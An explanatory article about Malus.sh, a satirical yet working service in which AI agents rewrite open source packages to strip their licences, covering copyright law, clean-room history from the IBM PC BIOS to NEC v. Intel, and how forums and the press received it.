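# Reactions to Malus.sh and the fear for volunteer-maintained software

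## Open source licences, volunteer maintainers and clean-room rewriting

Malus.sh, a satirical website from 2026, also sells a working service in which AI agents rewrite an open source package so that the buyer can use it without the original licence. This alarmed programmers because much of the world's software runs on code that volunteers write and give away, and the licence sets out the little they want in return. If AI can remove the licence, companies could use the work without owing the volunteers anything, even credit. How much harm this would do depends on what the licences require and on copyright law's distinction between ideas and their expression, which goes back to a nineteenth-century dispute over account books.

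Open source software has a public licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on its source code (the text that programmers write and read). Much of it comes as packages, each of which does one fairly narrow job. The packages a program needs in order to run are its dependencies. Packages have dependencies of their own, so a programmer who installs one may get dozens. Ideally, each package has a maintainer, who reviews changes, fixes bugs and publishes releases, often unpaid.

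### What a licence asks of a company

An imaginary package called datefix converts dates typed in different styles into one standard form. It is a few hundred lines long, and one volunteer wrote it over some weekends. A company wants to build it into an accounting program that it sells without disclosing the source code.

If the volunteer chose the MIT licence, the best-known permissive licence, the company may use and change datefix, keep its changes secret and charge whatever it likes. Its only duty is attribution, which means including the volunteer's copyright notice and the licence text with the code. In practice, the company adds an entry to a file of third-party notices that hardly any customers open. Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, adds a few smaller duties, such as marking the files that the company changed.

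Now suppose the volunteer chose the GPL, a copyleft licence. On the usual reading, a company that ships a program with datefix built into it must offer its customers the source code of the whole program under the GPL, and those customers may then pass it on. A seller of closed software normally won't accept this, so it looks for another package, writes its own, or asks the volunteer for a separate paid licence. The LGPL, a related licence, lets the company keep the accounting program closed, provided that it shares its changes to datefix and lets customers swap in a modified version of datefix. The GPL's duties begin only when someone passes the software on, so a company that just runs it on its own servers doesn't have to share the source. Under the AGPL, another related licence, a company that modifies the package and lets people use it over a network must offer them the source.

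Both kinds of licence rest on copyright. The volunteer owns the copyright in datefix as soon as they save the file, and by default nobody else may copy, change or distribute it. A licence gives others permission to do so under certain conditions. A company that ignores the conditions has no permission, and the volunteer can sue it for infringement.

For the same reason, a licence binds only people who need the permission it gives. A company whose programmers write their own date reader from scratch owes the volunteer nothing, even if the result does exactly what datefix does. Much therefore depends on what counts as writing their own.

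### How much rests on volunteers

Black Duck, a company that audits code for security and licensing problems, reported in 2025 that 97 percent of the 965 commercial codebases it examined in 2024 contained open source components. The sample is not random, since many of the audits come before a merger or a purchase. The figure also includes projects that large companies pay people to maintain, so the share that depends on volunteers is smaller by an unknown amount.

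Even a small package can cause trouble. Left-pad was a JavaScript package of 11 lines that added spaces or other characters to the front of text. When its developer deleted it from the public registry in 2016, software builds failed at companies around the world. Many of them had no idea they used it, because it had come in as a dependency of a dependency.

### Ideas, expression and derivative works

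Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The leading American case is *Baker v. Selden*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1879. In 1859 Charles Selden had taken steps to copyright a book that explained a new system of book-keeping and included ruled forms for using it. A man named Baker later sold account books that achieved much the same result with differently arranged forms, and Selden's widow sued. The Court held that the author of a treatise cannot use copyright to claim exclusive rights to the system it describes. Owning a method requires a patent, which is harder to get and expires sooner.

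The ruling came when copyright was expanding. Copyright had begun as a limited right to reprint a text, and as claimants tried to extend it, judges looked for ways to contain it. Primary Sources on Copyright, a scholarly archive, describes *Baker v. Selden* as part of that effort. Congress later wrote most of the rule into statute. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", among other things (Brock, 1989, in *Current Cases*).

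Under this rule, nobody owns datefix's behaviour of accepting "4 March 26" and returning 2026-03-04. The volunteer owns the text of the program and, to a degree that courts have never quite settled, its structure, so changing every word is not enough to avoid infringement. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works", and its first example is a translation. A French translation of an English novel may share hardly a word with the original and still need the author's permission. By the same reasoning, a programmer who converts datefix line by line into another programming language has very probably made a derivative work, and if the original was under the GPL, the GPL applies to the new version too.

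Independent creation is different. To win an infringement case, the owner has to prove that the defendant copied, and also that the copying took enough protected expression to count as improper. Without copying there is no infringement, however alike the two works turn out to be. Originality has the same root: in the U.S. District Court's *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (1989), a case about computer chips, Judge William Gray explained that a work is original if its author created it independently and it has a modicum of creativity. Two volunteers who never heard of each other could write near-identical date readers, and each would own a copyright. (Patents work the other way. Someone who infringes a patent gets no relief from having thought of the invention alone, which is why a rewrite can clear away copyright claims and leave patent claims standing.)

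A related rule applies when an idea can sensibly be coded in only one or two ways. Lawyers say that the idea and its expression then merge, and copying the code is not infringement, because otherwise the first author would own the idea. A three-line routine that checks for leap years is a likely example.

Copyright owners seldom have a witness to the copying, so they usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are substantially similar. A programmer who has read datefix and then writes something close to it is therefore in a weak position. The programmer may have worked it out independently, but nobody can check that, and the programmer may not be sure either. Companies invented the clean-room rewrite to deal with this problem.

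### Two teams and a specification

The method became famous through the IBM PC, which went on sale in 1981. IBM built it largely from parts anyone could buy. The main exception was the BIOS, a program of about eight kilobytes stored on a chip on the main board. It started the computer and passed requests from other software to the screen, keyboard and disks. A rival's computer could run software written for the IBM PC only if its BIOS handled those requests in the same way.

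IBM had also printed the BIOS source code in its technical manuals, so many engineers in the industry had read it, though they were not allowed to copy it. According to motd.co's *Phoenix Technologies* (2013), a blog history, the software company Phoenix also recognised that two good low-level programs that do the same job on the same hardware will resemble each other in places. Phoenix therefore needed to be able to show where every line of its BIOS came from, because it could never have shown that no part matched IBM's.

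It went about this as follows.

1. Engineers who had read IBM's listings, and whom Phoenix therefore treated as "contaminated", wrote a specification of what the BIOS did. An entry might state that when a program triggers interrupt 10 (in hexadecimal) with the value 0E in one register, the BIOS shows the character held in another register and moves the cursor along. The specification contained none of IBM's code.
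2. The specification then went to "clean" engineers who had never seen that code. In later practice a lawyer usually reads it first, to catch any protected material that has slipped in.
3. The clean engineers wrote a new BIOS from the specification alone. Phoenix made a point of the fact that its programmer had come from a different family of processors and had no earlier experience with Intel's, the kind inside the IBM PC.
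4. Where the result failed to run IBM software properly, the first group could correct or extend the specification, and the second group tried again. This took months.

A clean-room rewrite produces records as well as a program. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a guide by American lawyers that deals mainly with trade secrets, lists possible components of a clean room, including a written protocol and a way to monitor what reaches the development team. In a dispute, the company can use these records to show that its programmers had nothing to copy from.

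The specification is the weak point of a clean-room rewrite. If it follows the original routine by routine, in the same order and with the same internal divisions, it could pass on some of the original's structure to people who never saw the code. According to motd.co, people who have never read the original cannot have copied it, however closely the programs match. That reasoning holds for the wording of the code, but not necessarily for its structure. No protocol settles in advance how much detail in a specification is too much.

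### Who did it first, and what the courts said

Accounts of Malus.sh disagree about which company used two teams to write a compatible BIOS. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, names Compaq, the site's creators name Phoenix, and others name Columbia Data Products. All three companies produced one, at different times and for different purposes.

Columbia announced its MPC 1600 in June 1982. The Computer History Museum's *Send in the Clones* calls it the first IBM PC clone and says engineers recreated the BIOS in a clean room without looking at IBM's code. However, the computer history podcast Advent of Computing (2019) looked for sources on the machine's design process and found little to confirm this account. Columbia filed for bankruptcy protection in 1985, which may explain the lack of sources. Compaq announced its Portable in November 1982, and the Computer History Museum credits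 it with having "legally reverse-engineered" the BIOS.

Columbia and Compaq each wrote a BIOS for their own computers. Phoenix followed in May 1984, but licensed its BIOS to any manufacturer that wanted one. History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* links that licensing to the rapid growth of the clone industry.

Some accounts add that IBM sued the clean-room companies and lost. This Day in Tech History's *Attack of the Clones*, for example, says that a lawsuit by IBM against Compaq was dismissed. This seems to be a legend. According to the Computer History Museum, IBM sued Eagle, which had copied the BIOS, and Columbia avoided a suit by using a clean room; the museum's account mentions no case against Compaq. Eagle settled, stopped production and wrote a replacement BIOS. Other copiers also settled, so the disputes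 over IBM's BIOS produced no ruling on the clean-room method. The important judgment of those years came in 1983, when a federal appeals court ruled on Franklin's copying of the software in the Apple II and rejected its argument that programs embedded in a chip fall outside copyright. The ruling made plain copying much riskier and gave other companies a reason to pay for a clean room, but it did not test the clean-room method.

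The case that people cite for the method, *NEC v. Intel*, is an odd fit because NEC had not used a clean room to develop its product. NEC, a Japanese electronics company, made processors that could stand in for Intel's 8086 and 8088. The dispute was over microcode, the instructions inside a chip that control how its circuits carry out each command. NEC admitted access to Intel's microcode, which it had under a licence agreement. The clean room came later, to produce evidence for the trial. Tech Monitor reported at the time that an engineer received the appropriate hardware, saw neither company's microcode, and wrote a third version.

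The third version resembled the other two in many of the short routines, and one of its sequences was identical to NEC's. Judge Gray called this version "compelling evidence" that the similarities came from technical constraints, which left little room to write those routines differently. According to Brock, Gray concluded that the short routines were protected, if at all, only against virtually identical copying, and that NEC's microcode as a whole was not substantially similar to Intel's.

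Intel would have lost anyway, because Judge Gray ruled that it had forfeited its copyright. About 10.6 percent of the copies of its microcode, nearly three million, had been distributed without the copyright notice that the law then required. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* reported that Intel was still content, because the judge had also confirmed that copyright can cover microcode.

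In 1989 a trial court accepted clean-room code as evidence of why two programs looked alike. It did not rule that a product is legally safe because two separate teams made it, and its decision did not bind other judges. If anything, the case helps people who never used a clean room, since NEC won even though its programmer had access to the original program.

In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a federal appeals court considered Connectix's copying of the PlayStation BIOS while it worked out how to imitate the console on a computer. The court found that this intermediate copying was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But Connectix had tried to separate its engineers and given up, so the ruling supports the first team's right to study a program but does not address the second team's output. The first team hardly needs that support with open source code, because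 the licence already lets anyone read it.

The method therefore rests on sound general principles and common industry practice, but it has less direct legal authority behind it than its reputation suggests. Marks & Clerk point out that no court has yet ruled on a version with AI agents in both rooms, which raises the further question of whether a model trained on the original code can count as clean.

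For forty years, clean-room rewriting mattered little to volunteers because it cost too much. This Day in Tech History puts Compaq's bill at $1 million, which made sense for a chip that would go into every computer the company sold. Hiring two teams and a lawyer was not worthwhile just to avoid crediting one volunteer in a notices file. Even for a GPL package, finding a substitute or complying with the licence was usually cheaper.

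## Malus.sh: the conference talk, the website and the paid service

On 31 January 2026, Dylan Ayrey and Mike Nolan told an audience in Brussels at FOSDEM, a large yearly conference for open source developers, that AI had almost removed this cost. Ayrey founded Truffle Security, a company built on an open source security tool he had written years before. Nolan is a software architect at the United Nations Development Programme, where he works mostly on software for countries' nature and climate programmes. Their talk in the legal and policy track, *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick*, was half lecture and half play. Near the end, Nolan announced a website, Malus.sh, that would rewrite a company's open source packages for a fee.

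### Left-pad and the account book

The speakers began with left-pad, the 11-line package whose deletion broke builds around the world in 2016. They used two ChatGPT conversations to produce a replacement, because a chatbot given the original might copy a line or two, and a company using the result would have trouble showing that nothing was copied. In the first conversation, they pasted in left-pad's code and asked for a detailed specification that contained none of it. The specification came out longer than the package. They then pasted the specification into the second conversation and asked for a program that met it, which ChatGPT produced within moments.

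This follows Phoenix's procedure closely, except that the same AI model fills both engineers' roles. Left-pad is a weak test of the procedure, though, because the package does one tiny job that can sensibly be coded in only a few ways. A court might well find that idea and expression merge, in which case even a direct copy would not infringe copyright. A fresh conversation also isn't equivalent to an engineer who has never seen the code, since left-pad is famous and ChatGPT's training data very probably included it.

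Much of the talk was a history of copyright, starting with monks who copied books by hand. Ayrey and Nolan wanted to show that the rules date from times when copying took real work. They also gave two reasons for having copyright. The British Parliament of the early eighteenth century meant it as an economic tool to weaken the publishers' monopolies and encourage authors. The French of the revolutionary period saw it as a moral right that authors earn by writing. The speakers asked the audience which reason they had in mind when thinking about their own code.

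The speakers had prepared an experiment based on *Baker v. Selden*. They estimated that Baker needed months to study Selden's book-keeping system and explain it in his own words, and perhaps a year or more to get his book to market. They gave Selden's book to an AI tool, had it explain the same system in new words, and put the result on sale on Amazon. This took about ten minutes, most of which they spent arguing about the cover. They asked whether the Supreme Court would have ruled the same way if Baker could have done that.

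The experiment shows only speed, because Selden's copyright expired long ago and anyone may reprint his book word for word. The speakers also suggested that Baker won because he had put in work of his own, but the Court didn't say that. Its reasoning would apply equally to a rival who finished in an afternoon.

404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* quotes Meredith Rose, a lawyer who works on copyright at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, making the point about speed more carefully. She said that much of the law assumes "human scale inefficiencies", and that courts accepted clean rooms partly because of the labour involved. As far as she could tell, though, the push-button version was technically correct under the law. Courts have said so little about clean rooms that her remark about labour is hard to confirm, but the speakers' argument doesn't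 depend on it. The rule that ideas are free never required effort; effort only limited how often people could use the rule to replace someone else's program. If AI removes the effort, the rule stays the same but does far more damage to authors. That gives legislatures a much stronger reason to reconsider the rule than it gives judges to ignore it.

Ayrey and Nolan had also interviewed an engineer named Dave who worked on the Phoenix BIOS. He objected to copying that makes the original investment worthless. When they pointed out that Phoenix had done something similar to IBM, he replied that Phoenix had put work into its version too. This is a decent answer on the French view of copyright, but a company that presses a button can't give it because it hasn't put in that work.

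The speakers also showed larger rewrites, including an early video game and the system software of the Apple II, which they ran in an emulator. The Apple II software took about an hour and was by far the hardest. In their programme entry, they claimed that AI agents could recreate 90 percent of the "open source supply chain" in seconds. They gave no measurement for this figure, and the hour the Apple II software took suggests that "seconds" applies to small packages.

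### The sales pitch

In the last part of the talk, Nolan played a salesman and Ayrey played his horrified partner. The salesman's complaints about open source came from real events. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java library that records what a program is doing, let attackers take over a computer by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The maintainer of node-ipc, a JavaScript package, protested the invasion of Ukraine by adding code that wiped files on computers with Russian or Belarusian internet addresses. Another maintainer sabotaged two of his own packages, colors.js and faker.js, because large companies used them and paid him nothing.

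Nolan said he had "clean-roomed" all of these. He offered to do the same for all of a company's dependencies and to deliver packages 100 percent free of CVEs, which are publicly catalogued security flaws.

The promise is easy to keep, because nobody has yet examined a new package and so it has no entries in the catalogue. A faithful rewrite could even reproduce the old flaw. Log4j's developers had deliberately made it look up addresses that it found in the text it was recording, so a complete specification would have included that feature. Mike McQuaid, who develops the package manager Homebrew, told 404 Media that buyers of such a rewrite get a snapshot with no maintenance. The rewrite does protect them from a maintainer who sabotages the next release, but a company can get the same protection free by staying on the old release until someone has checked the new one.

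Ayrey and Nolan acted out a quarrel during the talk, so their lines are poor evidence of what either man believes. Ayrey asked why Nolan had brought the scheme to FOSDEM, of all conferences. Nolan answered that this track attracted the lawyers of many future customers, that open source had lost, and that he was tired of being on the losing side. Ayrey then walked away from the partnership, and the audience heard Nassim Taleb's parable of the turkey, whose trust in the people who feed it grows every day until just before Thanksgiving.

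### MongoDB and TruffleHog

One exchange in the act was about a real company, MongoDB, which makes a popular database. According to their programme entry, Ayrey and Nolan took up the subject after MongoDB used an AI agent in 2025 to take thousands of lines of code from a copyleft project. By the same account, the company then recreated the code with Cursor, an AI programming tool, released it under the Apache licence and left the prompts in the repository, where anyone could read them. On stage, Nolan said the project was Ayrey's own TruffleHog and that MongoDB had taken 700 rules from it. Ayrey agreed, and said the job was messy enough to leave some of the original code in the result.

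TruffleHog searches source code for passwords and access keys that programmers have left there by mistake. Each of its rules describes what one kind of key looks like. Many GitHub keys, for example, begin with "ghp_". Debian, a Linux distribution that packages the tool, lists it under the AGPL. MongoDB's competing tool, Kingfisher, has an Apache licence.

Some of the public record fits the accusation. MongoDB released Kingfisher on 16 June 2025, and four days later Rudra (2025), in *MongoDB Launches an Open Source Real-Time Secret Scanner*, reported that it came with over 700 built-in rules. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open source projects, dates the repository to 8 May 2025, less than six weeks before the release. That is a short time to write 700 rules by hand, but the first public version was already numbered 1.9.0, so MongoDB had probably been working on it privately. By March 2026 the repository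 also contained a file of instructions for coding agents, which suggests that Kingfisher's developers use them, but it is not evidence about TruffleHog.

MongoDB gives a different account of Kingfisher's origins. *Introducing Kingfisher* says the tool was built on a modified copy of Nosey Parker, another tool of the same kind, and describes TruffleHog as a slower competitor. Nosey Parker's Apache licence allowed MongoDB to use the code if it kept the notices. MongoDB's *Changelog* never names TruffleHog, but an entry from soon after the launch records an update "to give proper attribution to Nosey Parker!", and the company added a notices file shortly afterwards. This suggests that the launch version did not properly credit even the project that MongoDB openly built on.

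The changelog starts with the first public release, so it couldn't show where the original rules came from. The accusation therefore rests mainly on Ayrey's word. He knows TruffleHog's code better than almost anyone, and he also runs a company that competes with Kingfisher. Similar rules would not prove much by themselves, because GitHub sets the format of its keys and two people who describe that format will write nearly the same pattern. Copied code would be much better evidence, as would prompts that told an agent to convert TruffleHog's files.

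If Ayrey is right, MongoDB had an agent read the original and convert it, rather than using a clean room. That would be closer to translating a novel than to what Phoenix did. The case would then show that a large company was willing to use AI to escape a copyleft licence, but not that the two-agent method produces good software or prevents lawsuits.

### What a customer pays for

Malus.sh sells the two-agent method as a service. Pieced together from the site, the talk and 404 Media's report, an order goes like this.

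1. The customer uploads the file in which a project lists its dependencies. For a JavaScript project this is package.json.
2. Malus charges $0.01 for each kilobyte of the packages on the list, through the payment company Stripe.
3. An AI agent writes a specification of each package.
4. A different agent writes new code from the specification.
5. Malus tests the performance of the new code and scans it for common security flaws.
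6. The customer receives the code under the "MalusCorp-0" licence, which the site presents as free of any attribution or copyleft duty.

Lodash, a popular collection of JavaScript utilities, takes up about 1,400 kilobytes, so at one cent per kilobyte a rewrite costs about $14. Datefix, the imaginary date converter, might be ten kilobytes and cost ten cents to rewrite. Compaq reportedly spent $1 million on its BIOS.

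Some customers would gain little. Lodash, for example, has an MIT licence, so a buyer spends $14 on a replacement that nobody maintains just to avoid one entry in a file of third-party notices. The purchase makes more commercial sense for a GPL or AGPL package, because those licences can also require the buyer to release source code.

### What the first agent reads

The site and the talk give conflicting accounts of step 3. According to the site, the agents that write the specifications see only public documentation, never the source code. In the talk's left-pad demonstration, the first chatbot read all of the source code. 404 Media reports that Malus follows the IBM example, in which the first team read the code, and that Malus will "ingest" whatever software the customer gives it. Neither 404 Media's description nor the comments it published from Nolan show which method the paid service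 uses.

The choice matters legally and for the quality of the code. A specification written from the source code can carry over some of the original's structure. One written from the documentation is much less likely to, but it can only be as good as the documentation. Suppose datefix's four-line README doesn't explain how the package reads "4/3/26", which the original treats as 4 March. An agent with only the README has to guess, and if it guesses 3 April, the company's accounting program will start putting invoices in the wrong month without any error message.

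Phalus, a free tool that users run on their own computers, aims to replicate the process behind Malus and gives a more detailed idea of how the documentation-only version could run. Its specification, in Docs.rs' *phalus 0.6.1*, is dated 24 March 2026. Phalus's author is independent of Malus, so the tool's design is not evidence of how Malus works.

In Phalus, the first agent may read the README, the published manuals, the release notes and the type definitions, which list a package's functions and the kinds of data they accept. A filter blocks source files and the package's tests, because tests can reveal how the code works inside. The agent writes ten documents, and the second agent receives only these. By default, the two agents are separated only by running in different conversations with an AI model, and the specification's example uses the same model for both. The user can put them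 in isolated containers instead. Phalus logs each transfer, which gives the user records similar to those a human clean room produces.

After the second agent finishes, Phalus compares the new code with the original and flags the package if the similarity passes a threshold, normally 70 percent. It also runs tests, but the first agent derived them from the same documentation as the specification. The tests can therefore catch the second agent's failure to follow the specification, but not something the specification left out, such as what datefix does with "4/3/26".

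A better test would be to buy a rewrite from Malus and run the original package's own tests on it. Nobody seems to have published such a test. In *Malus.sh*, a post on the electronics forum Elektroda, the moderator p.kaczmarek2 wrote that the site really works and can rewrite a module, but showed no purchase or output. 404 Media also states that the tool does what it advertises, citing Nolan's assurance that "It works." He may well be right, since current coding agents can easily rewrite small packages. How well the service handles large or badly documented packages is unknown.

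### The joke and the company

Nolan said on stage that the audience could already visit the site and pay. The earliest mention of the site elsewhere is Besse's *Clean Room as a Service*, a post on the discussion site Lemmy from about 5 March 2026. A week later the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *MALUS*, called Malus.sh "brutal satire", though he admitted he had needed a moment to be sure.

The name is pronounced "malice", and the site is written in the voice of a company that openly says what others might only think. For customers who dislike sharing their improvements, the text reads, "Your shareholders didn't invest in your company so you could help strangers". The text on attribution reads, "Those maintainers worked for free—why should they get credit?" The site also carries invented testimonials, including one from a Dr. Heinrich Offshore.

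The jokes slightly exaggerate the burden of open-source licences. One complaint on the site is that some licences make companies "contribute improvements back", but not even the GPL requires companies to send anything to the original author.

The business behind the jokes is real but tiny. Nolan told 404 Media that Malus is a registered company with a bank account and that it is profitable, with "probably hundreds" of dollars so far. It isn't clear whether he meant revenue or profit. If he meant revenue, $200 to $900 would pay for 14 to 64 packages the size of lodash. That shows that a few people paid, perhaps out of curiosity, but not that companies are replacing their dependencies this way. Companies that wanted to could use their own coding agents instead.

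Nolan charged real money and delivered a real product ("The Stripe charge will provide you the thing," as he put it) because he expected developers to dismiss a mere satire. He has published research on open source communities for more than a decade, and he told 404 Media that developers had largely dismissed it because they thought they were too special to end up on the losing side of layoffs. He hoped the paid service would make them think critically about their own position, which he considers exploited.

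Malus also inspired Phalus, a tool that keeps its process but drops the fake testimonials. Its author credits Ayrey and Nolan, warns of "serious ethical and legal questions", and says the tool is for research and education, not for evading licences. Anyone with access to an AI model can nevertheless run it without paying Malus.

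## How developer forums and the press received Malus.sh

By 24 March, the date on the Phalus specification, programmers had been arguing about Malus.sh for almost three weeks. Besse's post on Lemmy drew only a few replies. One person wrote, "Genuinely can't tell because every real AI Bro startup reads like satire." The site reached far more people that month through Hacker News, a link-sharing forum popular with programmers and start-up founders. Willison linked to the site on 12 March. Michael Paulson, who comments on programming news on YouTube as ThePrimeagen, also covered the talk, and the first magazine to pick it up did so through his channel.

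### Who got the joke

404 Media later wrote that people on Hacker News soon recognised the satire. Many did, though some realised only after seeing the invented testimonials or being told by another commenter. But in the online chat for the FOSDEM talk, one viewer said that nearly everyone they had shown the site to had missed the joke. The viewer wasn't sure whether the talk had worked.

A developer who blogs at playspoon.com also missed the satire. In *GPL Violation as a Service* (2026), posted on 19 March, the developer first suspected sarcasm, but decided the company was serious after reading the line about shareholders and strangers. The post ends by asking readers not to use the service. A later update states that the site is satirical, although anyone who followed the link could still have paid for a rewrite.

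The developer also makes an argument that came up again in other discussions, that if a company may use AI to rewrite open source code as closed code, anyone may use it to rewrite closed code as open source. The law supports this, since it leaves ideas free for anyone to use, whoever had them. Rewriting closed code is harder in practice, because an agent can read all of an open source package but usually has only the manual and behaviour of a closed program to work from.

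The developer's other argument is about the drone maker DJI. The developer says that DJI's Naza flight controller contained code from MultiWii, a GPL project, that the disassembled firmware made this obvious, and that nobody ever took DJI to court. This is one person's account, and the post includes no documents to support it. If it is accurate, a large company escaped a copyleft licence without AI because nobody enforced it. A company willing to do that would gain little from Malus except a more plausible defence in court.

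People had trouble telling whether Malus.sh was a joke because the obvious check is whether the product exists, and it does. On PieFed, a forum site connected to Lemmy, a commenter under 404 Media's article teased the others for falling for a fake. Someone replied that Malus.sh was satire but not fake. Another commenter compared it to a boss who says you're fired, laughs, tells you to laugh too, and has really fired you.

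### The first articles

PC Gamer published its article around 1 April, under a headline that added "killing open source software" to the awful things AI might lead to. The writer began by discussing what it means to code or to be conscious, then retold the talk without interviewing anyone. He thought the site "a little tongue-in-cheek" and took its purpose to be a warning about AI, which matches what Nolan later said. He also asked whether a model trained on a package could ever work from the specification alone.

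On stage, Nolan's salesman used the Log4j flaw to frighten customers into buying rewrites. PC Gamer treated this sales pitch as a real argument for making open source software proprietary, and added that unpaid maintainers might have less incentive to fix things than paid programmers. That may be true of some maintainers, but a private copy has no maintainer.

TechSpot ran a shorter piece at about the same time, also without interviews, and called the talk a "partly-satirical demonstration". Like PC Gamer's article, it quotes the line "If we don't do it, someone else will" from the stage quarrel and mentions Minecraft needing an urgent patch. One writer had probably read the other's article. PC Gamer's may well have come first, since Minecraft is the sort of detail a games magazine would add.

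TechSpot wrote that Ayrey and Nolan had shown how AI can reproduce entire open source projects. This is true of left-pad, but that project is tiny. TechSpot also questioned whether an AI rewrite "still counts as fair use or independent creation". Those are different defences, and a company would need different evidence for each.

Slashdot, a news site where readers submit stories and argue about them, then picked up TechSpot's text. The reader ZipNada submitted it, and it appeared on 1 April as *AI Can Clone Open-Source Software In Minutes*. The account was third- or fourth-hand by then. Because of the date, several commenters decided that the whole thing was an April Fools' joke, and one admired how believable it was "to the stupid". The talk was already two months old, and Malus.sh had been online for at least four weeks.

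### The OECD's incident entry

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports about AI and sorts the events into incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. Its 31 March entry, *AI Tools Enable Cloning and Privatization of Open-Source Software, Raising IP Concerns*, classes Malus.sh as an incident and lists the harm as economic and the affected group as "civil society".

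According to the entry, the harm is "realized and ongoing" because the tool is operational and can produce such code rapidly. The monitor labels this explanation as AI-generated. It also warns readers not to report its contents as the official views of the OECD or its members.

The reasoning is poor. A tool's ability to do something is not evidence that it has hurt anyone, and the entry names no package, no buyer and no maintainer who lost anything. It also assumes the rewrites directly violate intellectual property rights, which is the point in dispute. PC Gamer had just described the method as "seemingly legal".

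Malus may still have caused harm. A few people had paid by late April, according to Nolan, and if any of them received code that copied protected parts of the original, someone's copyright was infringed. But nobody has produced such a rewrite and compared it with its source, so "hazard" was the right label on the available evidence. The mistake is small, but researchers who use databases like this to count AI harms would count Malus as a case in which harm had already happened.

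### 404 Media's interviews and Futurism's retelling

404 Media published its article on 21 April, almost seven weeks after the Lemmy post, and was the first outlet to interview people. It spoke to Nolan, Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, the lawyer Meredith Rose, and Dan Blanchard, who had used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite a Python library called chardet. The article quotes Ayrey only from the talk and quotes no customers. It is the source of what the public knows about the company's finances, and of the clearest statement that the site is both satire and a functioning business. 404 Media also used chardet to show that people were already doing in earnest what Malus did as satire.

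404 Media's headline, *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright*, makes a stronger claim than the article does. 404 Media also reported the opposing view, that anything a language model writes is derivative because the model was trained on other people's code. Blanchard conceded that the original chardet was in Claude's training data but maintained that his version was not derivative.

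Some of the background is wrong or imprecise. 404 Media wrote that open source licences normally require credit and require derivative works to keep "the same permissive license", which confuses permissive licences with copyleft ones. It also wrote that reverse engineering IBM's computer would have infringed IBM's copyright, when it was copying the BIOS that would have done so. The statement that case law has validated the clean room goes further than the rulings in *NEC v. Intel* or *Sony v. Connectix*.

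Futurism, a technology news site, had published its own version by 26 April. In *Devious New AI Tool “Clones” Software*, Victor Tangermann credited 404 Media and quoted only Nolan, Blanchard and the Malus website, with no interviews of his own. He began with AI companies, whose popular products, he wrote, "were built by pillaging copyrighted material without permission", and presented Malus as the latest consequence, whereas 404 Media had begun with what the tool does to open source.

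This makes the story easier to follow for people who have never heard of copyleft, but it blurs two separate complaints. A novelist objects that an AI company copied their book to train a model. A maintainer whose package goes through Malus may have the same complaint, but also objects that a customer gets a substitute for the package without its licence. That second complaint would remain even if the model had not been trained on the package.

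Tangermann also left out the doubt about training data, stating as fact that AI tools can replicate a program "without being exposed to its underlying code", although 404 Media had reported Blanchard's concession. He did not include Rose and McQuaid, so his story lacked the only lawyer and the argument about maintenance. He mentioned "real paying customers" but not that they had brought in "probably hundreds" of dollars, so a reader could easily imagine a thriving start-up.

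Tangermann's paraphrase of Blanchard is close to the opposite of what Blanchard told 404 Media. Blanchard had said that licences were never the real barrier to rewrites, citing Linux, the IBM-compatible BIOSes, and Wine, which runs Windows programs on other systems. He thought the obstacles were time and money. Tangermann wrote that Blanchard thinks it is too late to return to a time when copyright licences protected software companies.

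Tangermann added that investors had sold shares in software companies such as Oracle earlier in the year because they feared customers would use AI to build their own versions of expensive products. He did not claim that Malus had caused the sell-off, and a business that had taken in a few hundred dollars could hardly have done so. Both do stem from AI making working replacements cheap to build, but a company like Oracle could lose paying customers, which most volunteers don't have.

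Some smaller errors help to show how the story travelled. 404 Media had described Nolan, correctly, as someone who researches the political economy of open source software and works for the United Nations. Tangermann ran these together into a single job, "United Nations political economy of open source software researcher". The same phrase turns up in Open Source For You's *Malus.sh Sparks Open Source Copyright Debate*, a short item online by 27 April, which therefore probably drew on Futurism. (Tangermann also credited HBO with *Halt and Catch Fire*, a television drama about the clone makers. It was an AMC series, and 404 Media had named no channel.)

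Open Source For You, a magazine for people who work with open source, covered Malus without interviewing maintainers or doing any other new reporting. It described Malus as "partly framed as satire", repeated that it had paying customers but didn't give the sum, and warned that AI copies could unsettle companies that rent out software online. Marks & Clerk, writing for clients, was more guarded, saying that Malus "claimed" to produce equivalent software and "purportedly" used a clean room to do it.

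### What the commenters argued

The two Slashdot discussions drew 125 and 120 comments, and the PieFed one drew 66. These comments don't show what developers in general think, because only those who care enough post, some post repeatedly, and jokes and outbursts get more attention than indifferent remarks. The comments are more useful as a collection of arguments, a few of which are better than anything in the April articles.

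Many people simply enjoyed Malus.sh. On 22 April, Slashdot posted an excerpt from 404 Media's report under the title *AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright*. In a highly rated comment, one reader asked whether the buyer of a broken clone could get support from the original project. Another wrote that he had always been able to clone open source software with the ordinary command for downloading a repository, but that everyone got upset when he put his own name on the result.

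Others were furious, though not all at the same people. On Lemmy, one commenter complained that the rich "have so much, but they just keep taking", and said open source was the last thing in computing that was still cool. On PieFed, some commenters were angry at Ayrey and Nolan. One argued that satire stops being satire once you provide the service and take money for it. Another accepted that it was a joke but hated it anyway, because so many awful things had started as jokes.

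A business owner on Elektroda, the electronics forum where p.kaczmarek2 introduced the site, was indifferent. He asked whether people who work for free were supposed to cry because someone else would do the same thing differently and charge for it. As an entrepreneur, he wrote, he wished those were his only problems. p.kaczmarek2 wondered whether some developers would stop sharing their work. The forum's administrator wrote that copyright "no longer exists" in the world of AI and that publishing a book on computer science was now rather pointless.

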